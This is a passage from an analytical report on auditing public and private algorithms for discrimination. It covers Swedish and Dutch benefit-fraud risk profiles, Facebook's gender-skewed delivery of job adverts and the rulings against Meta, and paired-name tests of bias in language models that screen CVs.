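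The agency withdrew the model within about seven weeks of the inspection, but did not give the inspection as its reason. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had taken the model out of use in order to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act. The agency did not expect to need the model again because employers now supplied data on when their staff were absent, which should make checks fairly accurate.

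All of these explanations could be true. An agency that was already reviewing its model might have acted sooner because an inspector had started asking questions, and the new data would have made the model easier to give up. Outsiders cannot separate these causes without the agency's internal records. If the AI Act played a part, it did so before its high-risk duties began.

The inspectorate had official access to the data, found unequal treatment and published its conclusion, but this did not end the model, which the agency used for about seven more years. The evidence is less clear about why the agency eventually withdrew it, and the agency has never said that bias was the reason.

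Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles elsewhere. Its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a March report to the government, describes them as an integrated part of the agency's work and names equal treatment as a central principle. One profile compares sickness benefit payments with the wages employers have reported for the same period. This may be fairer than a score that depends on a parent's resemblance to people who made mistakes, because it starts from a discrepancy in the person's own records. To know whether it is, the agency would still have to compare results by group.

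### What auditors found across Swedish agencies

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examines what seven government agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, did to prevent discrimination, and concludes that this work was not effective. The agencies mostly reacted to complaints, and they seldom based preventive measures, such as training in public-service values, on any analysis of where discrimination might occur. The auditors did not themselves test decisions for discrimination.

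Complaints are a poor way to detect a biased model. A parent may notice a late payment but cannot know that a score caused it, or that men who had done nothing wrong were investigated less often. The agencies could name only two cases of proven ethnic discrimination in their decisions from 2015 to 2025. Because it is hard for one person to recognise a pattern, this count is weak evidence of how often discrimination occurs.

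Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026, full report in Swedish) found that only the police had used statistics on decisions to look for signs of ethnic discrimination. The Social Insurance Agency had sometimes compared rejection rates for claimants born in Sweden and those born abroad, but not to look for discrimination. It had done more than most in other ways, including an exercise in which colleagues listened to each other's calls for signs of unequal treatment. The agency found that staff tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases.

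Several agencies told the auditors that they did not know how to check for ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection law. The concern is genuine, but most of them had not looked into which methods were allowed. Riksrevisionen notes that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data and suggests grouping people by region of origin, where the law permits it. The inspectorate had already shown in 2018 that a comparison by foreign background was possible for the parental benefit.

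In its reply of 20 August, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (Regeringen, 2026), the Swedish government accepts that weak prevention creates a clear risk of discrimination going unnoticed. It has told the Equality Ombudsman, the national equality body, to help agencies examine risks of discrimination, including those from AI and automated decisions. The Ombudsman must report by 1 March 2028 on how agencies have used this help.

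## Dutch student grant checks

In 2024 the Dutch education agency, DUO, avoided the data protection problem that worried the Swedish agencies by asking the national statistics office to count its students by origin. The counts covered fraud checks in 2014 and 2019. In both years, most of the students DUO selected for checks had a non-European background.

DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home, so DUO sent inspectors to visit a small number of recipients. From 2012 to 2023, DUO calculated a risk score for every recipient with a short formula, and staff used the scores to choose whom to visit.

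### Three ordinary criteria

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms, sets out the formula:

Risk score = education multiplier × (points for age and distance + points for address history)

Younger students and those registered close to their parents generally got more points. The address-history points depended on the student's current age and their ages when they left home and when they moved to their present address. DUO then multiplied the student's total by a factor that depended on their type of education.

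| Type of education | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Lower vocational (mbo 1–2) | 1.2 |
| Upper vocational (mbo 3–4) | 1.1 |
| Higher professional (hbo) | 1.0 |
| University (wo) | 0.8 |

Suppose two students are the same age, live equally far from their parents and have 80 points each before type of education is counted. The lower vocational student then scores 96 and the university student 64, so the first scores 50% higher only because of the type of education.

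None of the three criteria mentioned origin, but type of education and distance from parents were proxies for it. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of grant recipients in lower vocational education and 13.2% of those at university. They made up 42.1% of recipients registered within a kilometre of their parents (but in a different postcode) and 11.1% of those 50 kilometres or more away. The age criterion partly offset this, because students over 25 got fewer points and more often had a non-European background.

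Distance is a sensible criterion, since a student has less obvious reason to rent a room two streets from home. Random checks in 2014 and 2017 gave some support for using it, at certain distances. They showed no clear link between age and misuse, and a link with type of education in 2014 but not in 2017. In answers to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, the government accepted that type of education had not been a justified criterion. Dutch equal treatment law does not protect type of education as such, but a criterion that disadvantages an ethnic group still needs a justification.

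DUO chose the criteria in 2010 based on staff experience and common sense. It based the weights on data about 934 students, but nobody recorded how it had selected the students, and the surviving spreadsheet no longer contains its formulas. If earlier investigators had picked those students because they looked suspicious, the weights would have reflected the same suspicions, and so would every later score.

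### What DUO's own records could not show

DUO held no data on students' migration background, so it could not have compared the groups. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had considered the problem. Between 2012 and 2022 DUO produced yearly reports on effectiveness and underwent privacy audits, but none of these covered bias. After the childcare benefits scandal it checked whether the profile discriminated directly and correctly concluded that it did not, but it seems never to have checked for indirect discrimination.

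DUO's selection criteria looked very effective. In 2014, DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected, against 3.6% in a random sample. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and court judgments, yet Algorithm Audit found no evidence that MPs, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO about them in the early years. Publishing selection criteria does little to reveal discrimination if readers lack data linking those criteria to a protected group.

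Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023) reports that journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had defended students accused by DUO. The lawyers said that 367 of their 376 clients (97.6%) had a migration background. Students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of all those DUO accused, but the figure was high enough to prompt an official investigation.

The education ministry hired the consulting firm PwC, which estimated students' backgrounds from statistics for their postcodes. Algorithm Audit had considered this method and rejected it because students who rent rooms in an area may differ greatly from its other residents. Based on PwC's study, the minister nevertheless acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised in March 2024 (Ministerie van OCW, 2024).

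### Linking the records to national statistics

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has records of where residents and their parents were born. It matched these with student records supplied by DUO and returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of more than ten people. The totals covered 1,401 groups, such as university students living far from their parents. DUO and Algorithm Audit could therefore compare groups without receiving any individual student's origin.

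Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students through each stage of the checks. A student has a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
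| Visited, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk and 6.2 times as likely to be selected. Their false positive share, with visits that found nothing counted as false positives, was three times as high. An internal memo, Ministerie van OCW's *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024), noted that the bias looked even stronger than in PwC's study, although the methods differed.

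In these figures, students whose grandparents were migrants count as Dutch, and everyone with roots outside Europe falls into a single category. Because the office supplied only totals, Algorithm Audit could not follow individual students or control for several circumstances at once. It also had to rely on DUO's data, and an earlier delivery was found in February 2024 to contain records from the wrong years. These limits are unlikely to account for a sixfold gap.

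Few private companies could arrange such a link. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an alternative that Algorithm Audit tried, a program that needs no data on origin. It sorts people into clusters and looks for clusters with unusual results. In one cluster of 27,196 students, 53% were rated high risk, compared with 3% in another cluster made up almost entirely of university students.

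The method pointed to vocational students living near their parents. Algorithm Audit considers it promising for that reason, but an analyst could have learned the same thing from the formula. The high-risk cluster contained only upper vocational students, although the share of students with a non-European background was highest in lower vocational education. An analyst would still have needed outside knowledge to connect the cluster with migration.

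### Staff made the gap wider

The formula accounts for only part of the difference. If staff had picked students at random from the highest risk category, 43.5% of those selected would have had a non-European background, but the actual figure was 63.2%. Among students whom the formula had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin.

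By 2019, the grant was mostly limited to vocational students. That year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than those of Dutch origin to be rated high risk (0.9 times as likely). Many had been born abroad and had parents whose address DUO did not know, which put them in an "unknown" category. Staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select them as students of Dutch origin, a disparity that a bias audit comparing only high-risk ratings would have missed.

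The instructions given to staff may explain much of this. Staff skipped student houses, where checks in 2013 had been difficult and had found little misuse. They were told to look for students registered near their parents or at an address with less than 12 square metres per resident, and they could also move a young student up the list for living with relatives. Distance from the parents' address therefore counted in both the risk score and the staff's selection. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit.

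The lists also showed each student's name. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced, but its study did not cover how the gap arose at this stage, so this is weak evidence that there was no prejudice. Algorithm Audit had earlier suggested hiding the names. Hiding them on half the lists would also have shown whether names made a difference.

The EU AI Act treats human oversight as a safeguard, but at DUO, where a person reviewed every selection, most of the disparity arose during that review.

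### Whether one group misused the grant more

DUO could have cited the results of its visits in its defence. The table implies that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. Judged by the false discovery rate, as in Amsterdam, the checks were harder on the other students.

That doesn't show that students with a non-European background cheated more often. If 3.6% of all recipients misused the grant, as the random sample suggests, roughly 9,000 students did so in 2014, and DUO caught 1,240 of them. Nobody knows the origins of the rest. Algorithm Audit compares the process to a magnifying glass because DUO found most misuse in the group where it looked hardest. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

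A large enough random sample could settle the question, as one largely did for women and men in Sweden, but DUO's samples were too small. The 2014 sample had 387 students and about 14 cases of misuse. If 22% of the students had a non-European background, the two groups' misuse rates would have to differ by about 4.5 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. That difference is larger than the average misuse rate.

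Objections to DUO's decisions did not reveal the problem either. Students with a non-European background made up 79% to 85% of those who objected in the four years studied, and their objections succeeded as often as other students' did. Equal treatment at that stage could not correct DUO's earlier choice of whom to visit.

### Unlawful checks and their cost

The minister stopped the use of the profile in summer 2023, less than a month after the journalists' findings appeared. Ministerie van OCW's *Update controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2023) states that DUO would select students only at random for the time being.

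In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the algorithm had been discriminatory, which made DUO's processing of personal data illegal. The authority found no objective justification for the criteria, according to the trade publication Computable. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) adds that DUO had failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked. Unlike its Swedish counterpart, the Dutch authority ruled on a profile that was no longer in use.

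That month the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. The LINDA. magazine article *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* puts the budget for this at €61 million. DUO began refunding students in September 2025.

Students will also receive damages. In a letter to parliament on 2 April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state was liable for breaching the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and that the home visits had violated students' privacy. The letter, from Ministerie van OCW (2026), sets out these offers:

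| Group | Students | Flat offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no fine or repayment order | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited, then fined or ordered to repay | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest |
| Visited in trials between 2009 and 2012 | Up to 4,000 | One of the same offers, if they come forward |

Students who were fined or had to repay can ask for an individual assessment instead, but they then lose the flat offer and may receive less. The ministry expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. The flat offers to the two larger groups would come to about €26 million before interest, so running the scheme may cost more than those payments. DUO will handle the claims itself, despite objections from some students, and aims to finish by 2030.

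Some of the money will go to people who really did live with their parents. The Ministerie van OCW called this undesirable when it announced the reversals, but argued that students would otherwise have to go to court to enforce their rights. DUO's missing records make the consequences of not testing unusually easy to see. The statistics office took a few months to make a comparison that could have been made before the first visit, twelve years earlier.

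The dispute over such profiles continues. Amnesty International (2024) argues that DUO discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to end data-driven profiling in public services altogether. DUO and the ministry are designing a new way to check the grant.

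### Whether the AI Act would cover the formula

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The Commission's guidelines on the definition, which do not bind the courts, also exclude some systems that use experience-based rules or very basic statistical predictions.

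DUO's profile probably falls outside the definition of an AI system, because people chose the criteria and the computer only added and multiplied. Algorithm Audit describes it as a rule-based algorithm without artificial intelligence. The best argument for including it is that DUO based the weights on data about past students. If a program had learned those weights, the formula would look more like a simple machine-learning model, but the missing documentation makes it hard to establish whether one did.

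If the formula is not an AI system, the Act would not require technical documentation, an examination of the data for bias, a fundamental rights impact assessment or an entry in the EU database. An agency would probably have to meet all four requirements if it trained a machine-learning model on the same three facts to decide whose benefits to investigate and reclaim, although a student visited by an inspector would notice no difference. An agency could avoid these requirements by replacing a documented model with a cruder, untested formula.

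Equality and data protection law apply to simple formulas as well as AI systems, and they were enough to make DUO's checks unlawful. But neither led DUO to measure the checks' effect on different groups while they were running. A law can cover simple formulas if it defines its scope by the decision rather than the technology, as Canada's impact assessment rules do. The definition in the Dutch algorithm register includes any set of rules that a computer follows automatically.

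## Facebook's delivery of job adverts

Most recruitment software judges people who have already applied for a job. Facebook acts earlier, by deciding who sees the advert. New York's audit law does not cover this stage, since people who never see an advert cannot apply. The AI Act does, because its list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job adverts as well as filtering applications. Meta, which owns Facebook, could argue that its delivery system is meant for adverts of every kind and not for recruitment, but it weakens that argument by treating job adverts as a special category with separate rules.

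### How a neutral advert reaches mostly one sex

An employer who buys an advert on Facebook chooses a budget, a goal such as clicks, and an audience, which might be every adult in France. Facebook then picks the people in that audience who will see it. Whenever there is a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction between the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

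Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Most advertisers also let Meta set their bids, so its software sets all three numbers.

Suppose a garage will pay €1 for each click on a job advert for a mechanic, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 3 cents for each man who sees it and 2 cents for each woman. If the best rival advert is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so only men see the job. In practice, the value of rival adverts varies from person to person, which makes the split less extreme, but an auction can still exaggerate a small difference in predicted interest.

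Men can also dominate the audience when both sexes are equally likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because advertisers prize younger women, which makes them more expensive to reach. In the garage example, the advert might be worth 3 cents for everyone while rivals offer 2.5 cents for men and 3.5 cents for women, so again only men would see it.

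### Earlier tests in the United States

In October 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as race and gender. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). Even after employers lost the ability to exclude women, Facebook's software could still show their adverts mostly to men.

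In a 2019 experiment, researchers advertised jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences balanced by gender and race, but Facebook delivered the adverts to skewed audiences. According to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), the experiment ruled out the advertiser's targeting and competition from other advertisers as causes of the skew.

The earlier study left open whether the skew reflected qualifications, which matter in US employment law. The 2021 study therefore compared adverts for jobs that need similar qualifications, such as delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Domino's drivers were mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. Facebook's delivery of the adverts followed the same pattern, which a difference in qualifications could not explain.

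### The Global Witness test

Global Witness, a British campaign group, ran a similar test in France, the Netherlands and four other countries. A lawyer for one of the complainants explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the group advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Global Witness states in *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) that its only restriction on the audience was that they be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. It chose clicks as the goal and left the rest to Facebook.

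According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, the results came from Ads Manager, the tool Facebook uses to show advertisers how their own campaigns performed. Napolitano reports the French figures below, and Ekklesia reports the others.

| Job advertised | Country | Share shown to women |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool teacher | France | 93% |
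| Mechanic | France | 6% |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% |
| Chef | Netherlands | About 21% |
| Preschool teacher | Average of six countries | 78.6% |
| Mechanic | Average of six countries | About 9% |

Assuming equal numbers of men and women in France use Facebook, a man was almost 16 times as likely as a woman to be shown the mechanic advert, which is an impact ratio of 0.06.

The test shows that Facebook delivered the adverts very unequally although the advertiser had expressed no preference. If women had simply cost more to reach, both French adverts should have gone mainly to men, but the preschool advert went overwhelmingly to women. The content of each advert must therefore have affected delivery, and the obvious explanation is Facebook's prediction of who would click. An outsider can't confirm this, or find out whether the prediction relied on a woman's sex, on her own past clicks,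 or on how other women had reacted.

The test also did not compare equally qualified people. If, for example, 5% of trained mechanics in France were women, an audience that was 6% female would roughly match the trained workforce, and a female mechanic might have been as likely to see the advert as a male one. This objection is weaker for the receptionist job, because women are very unlikely to make up 97% of the people capable of doing it.

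### Two decisions against Meta

The Global Witness results led to complaints to equality bodies and data protection authorities in both countries. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta Ireland had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender.

Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers, summarise the Institute's reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job adverts on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate in showing them, even though employers write them. The Institute found that the test results were enough to presume indirect discrimination and that Meta failed to refute the presumption. It also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes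 and counteract them, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so.

This reasoning largely overcomes the limits of an outside test. Once the complainants had shown a large gap, Meta had to explain it, so they did not have to identify which part of the system caused it. Meta had the code and data, and could have shown, for example, that equally qualified men and women saw the adverts equally often.

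Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta acknowledged gender can be one of the algorithm's data points. That admission might have supported a finding of direct discrimination. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Institute instead treated delivery as a neutral practice that disadvantages one sex. It did not find age discrimination, although the complainants' lawyer told Anadolu Ajansı that some age groups had seen the adverts more than others.

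On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's delivery of job adverts. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make delivery non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. Meta rejected the decision, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Neither decision has the force of a court judgment. The French one is a recommendation, and the Dutch one is not legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. There is no clear public sign that either decision has changed how Facebook delivers job adverts in Europe.

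### The sports magazine defence

According to Napolitano, Meta told the French regulator that its algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advert, and compared this to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. This argument has some merit, because employers want applicants, and showing an advert to women who ignore it helps neither them nor the employer.

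But anyone can buy a sports magazine, while Facebook users do not choose their adverts and cannot know which jobs they have missed. The defence also depends on what the prediction is based on. If Facebook shows the mechanic advert to people who read about engines, a woman who does so will see it. If it lowers her score because other women seldom click on such adverts, she misses the advert because of her sex, whatever her interests. Meta could have used internal evidence to show which happens.

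Meta also pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. According to Dotto, this rule applies in the United States, Canada and over 40 European countries and territories, including France and the Netherlands. The rule doesn't address the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender.

### What the US settlement required

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over its delivery of housing adverts and settled within days. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to even out delivery by sex and estimated race, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

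The system compares the people who see an advert with its eligible audience, meaning those who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. If one group is underrepresented among the people who see the advert, the system adjusts the bids. For sex, the variance is the gap in percentage points between women's share of the eligible audience and their share of the advert's showings. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the showings, the variance is 10 percentage points. By the same measure, the variance for the French adverts would have been 43 percentage points for preschool teachers and 44 for mechanics, assuming that half of the eligible audience were women.

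The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts that had to stay within 10% and 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm proposed and paid by Meta and accepted by the Department, checked the results. The figures for January to April 2023 come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and cover adverts shown at least 300 times. The last column gives the stricter targets that applied later.

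| Variance | Target | Achieved | Later target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met every target, but a variance of 10% still allows an advert aimed at an evenly balanced audience to be delivered in a 60:40 split, which is an impact ratio of 0.67. The measure also counts how often an advert is shown rather than how many people see it. As Imana and colleagues point out, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would therefore count as equally delivered.

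Meta could also meet the target without correcting its largest campaigns, because every advert counts equally, however often it is shown. Under the later target for race, about a fifth of adverts may exceed 10%. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. Nobody has shown that Meta neglected its largest housing adverts.

### Housing adverts improved more than job adverts

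To find out what the system changed, Imana's team ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20. They declared one advert in each pair as a housing advert, which switched the system on for that advert. Facebook can reject undeclared housing adverts, so the team used adverts for other things, such as golf, universities and a hair product.

All 18 pairs tested for race had a variance above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The results for sex are less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs. The researchers also had to estimate the eligible audience from the adverts that ran with the system, which makes those adverts look closer to the target than they may have been. But the shift in viewers is visible without that estimate. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair product's audience without the system and 43–44% with it.

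Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the same hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its audience was Black and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used a single advert shown to three audiences and did not cover sex, but it suggests that the system did much less where no court required results. The official reports could not have revealed this because they covered only housing.

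With Meta's system on, however, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advert, so the gap narrowed without benefiting either group. This loss of reach was avoidable. When the researchers split the $20 equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did in most comparisons.

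These experiments matter to the European cases because indirect discrimination is hard to justify when a less restrictive practice is available. Meta has already built a system that makes delivery more equal while still looking for people likely to respond. The company would have to explain why it cannot do the same for job adverts in France.

Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The Department's case page lists five reports by the reviewer, the last updated in December 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the same standard since the oversight ended.

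### What each level of access can prove

The tests of Facebook reached different conclusions partly because the testers could see different things. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can feed a system inputs of their choice and observe the outputs. The main levels of access would apply to Facebook roughly as follows.

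| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Women and men saw an advert unequally often | The cause |
| Black-box | Changing only a user's sex changes the result | Which calculation is responsible, and what the developers intended |
| Intermediate scores | The gap arises in the predicted clicks, the bid or the quality score | Why the prediction differs |
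| Code and model | The prediction uses sex or a proxy for it | How often this affects real users |
| Training data and delivery records | Where the pattern came from, and whom it affected | What the company knew |
| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company tested for bias, and which alternatives it rejected | Whether the tests were sound, unless the auditor can repeat them |

Global Witness had slightly less than black-box access. It could choose the advert, but it could not hold rival adverts constant or show its advert to two users who differed only in sex. A CV-screening program is easier to test this way, using paired CVs like those suggested for the Ghent tool.

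Guidehouse had official status, yet in some respects it had less information than an ordinary advertiser. Meta gave it totals for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculated the results from these and found a difference of 0.0% from Meta's figures. This shows that Meta calculated the results correctly, but not that the totals were accurate. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data and found that the random noise Meta adds to protect privacy could make delivery look less equal than it was. But it placed no adverts of its own and received no information about costs, so it could not have discovered that adverts were reaching fewer people.

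Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need full access, partly because they cannot tailor a standard test to every system's inner workings. For Facebook, an auditor could learn a great deal from the intermediate scores. If the predicted click rate for the mechanic advert were much lower for women than for men with similar browsing histories, Meta would find it hard to maintain its defence that it looks for interested people. If the rates were equal, the auditor would look at prices next.

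Even those scores would not show whether Meta had monitored its algorithm for stereotypes, as the Dutch Institute says it must. An investigator needs internal test reports and answers from staff to establish that. If the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to Facebook's delivery system, equality bodies will be able to get some of those documents through the market surveillance authority.

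## Language models that screen job applicants, and the people who review their choices

Employers may use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary words, to read job applicants' CVs. Outsiders can test such a model more easily than they can test Facebook's delivery system. However, they usually test the model alone, with their own prompt (the instructions given to the model), whereas employers use a product built on such a model and a recruiter usually makes the final choice.

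### The paired test

In a paired test, researchers submit the same CV under names that suggest different groups and compare the results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to an experiment published in 2004. Economists sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

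A language model can judge thousands of such pairs, and researchers need no data on the ethnic origin of real applicants. Names can also suggest a person's education or income, so careful researchers use many different names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

A paired test can miss indirect discrimination. If a model marks down career breaks, it will mark down both versions of a CV that contains one, so the test will show no difference even though women who took parental leave would lose out. To find this kind of discrimination, an auditor has to compare results for real applicants, as New York City's hiring audit law requires.

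### Average scores and decisions

Suppose a model scores five CVs, each under a man's name and a woman's name.

| CV | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 92 |
| 2 | 80 | 82 |
| 3 | 71 | 69 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 70.2 | 70.2 |

The averages are identical. But if the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, four of the men and only two of the women get an interview, an impact ratio of 0.5. With a cut-off of 60, four men and four women would. The averages can also differ without changing any decision. If the model gave every woman three points less than the man with the same CV, the same people would still get interviews at a cut-off of 60.

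A small gap between groups can also hide many changed decisions that cancel out. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recommended inviting applicants with Black names 3.01 percentage points more often than those with White names. However, the name changed its decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). The gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, because any different name might change a borderline decision. Researchers could check this by comparing pairs of names from the same racial group.

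### Results in opposite directions

The oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names and men. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names or men. The table shows six of the 14 models, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
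| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The two smallest gaps, 0.18 and 0.37 points, could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The researchers suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past equality and then closer to it. This explanation fits OpenAI's models but is hard to confirm without knowing how each developer trained its models.

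*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese experiment, also found a preference for women. All five models it tested favoured female names when assessing Japanese-style CVs for jobs in finance and healthcare, even when told to disregard names and gender.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite when they asked models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models. Each model acted as both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for men.

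The conflict may come partly from the question, since a model could invite more women to interviews and still expect them to earn less. It also comes from the CVs, because Keita's team changed more than names, for instance by describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller experiment with 300 CVs and four models, the team tested these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-style descriptions raised every model's estimate, both in the role of ordinary recruiter and in the role of senior expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate for three of the four models as ordinary recruiters, but for only one as a senior expert. Where the team could detect an effect from name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

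Separate results for women and for Black applicants may also hide bias against groups defined by both race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite a test of about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men.

A provider therefore can't assume that its model has the bias people expect from human recruiters. A tool that favors women can still be unlawful in Europe, because equality law protects men too.

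### Fair on a simple prompt, unequal on a realistic one

A model's bias can also depend on details unrelated to the applicant. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first repeated the usual kind of test, giving models real CVs from information technology under different names, with a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four of the open models (those whose internal workings anyone can download) they tested.

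The researchers then added information an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the CVs and the instructions against discrimination the same.

| Prompt | Model | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Mistral Small 24B | About 2 points |
| With details about Meta | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
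| With details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, but the model explains its reasoning first | The same three models | No measurable gap |
| The same, plus "only accept candidates in the top 10%" | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returned |

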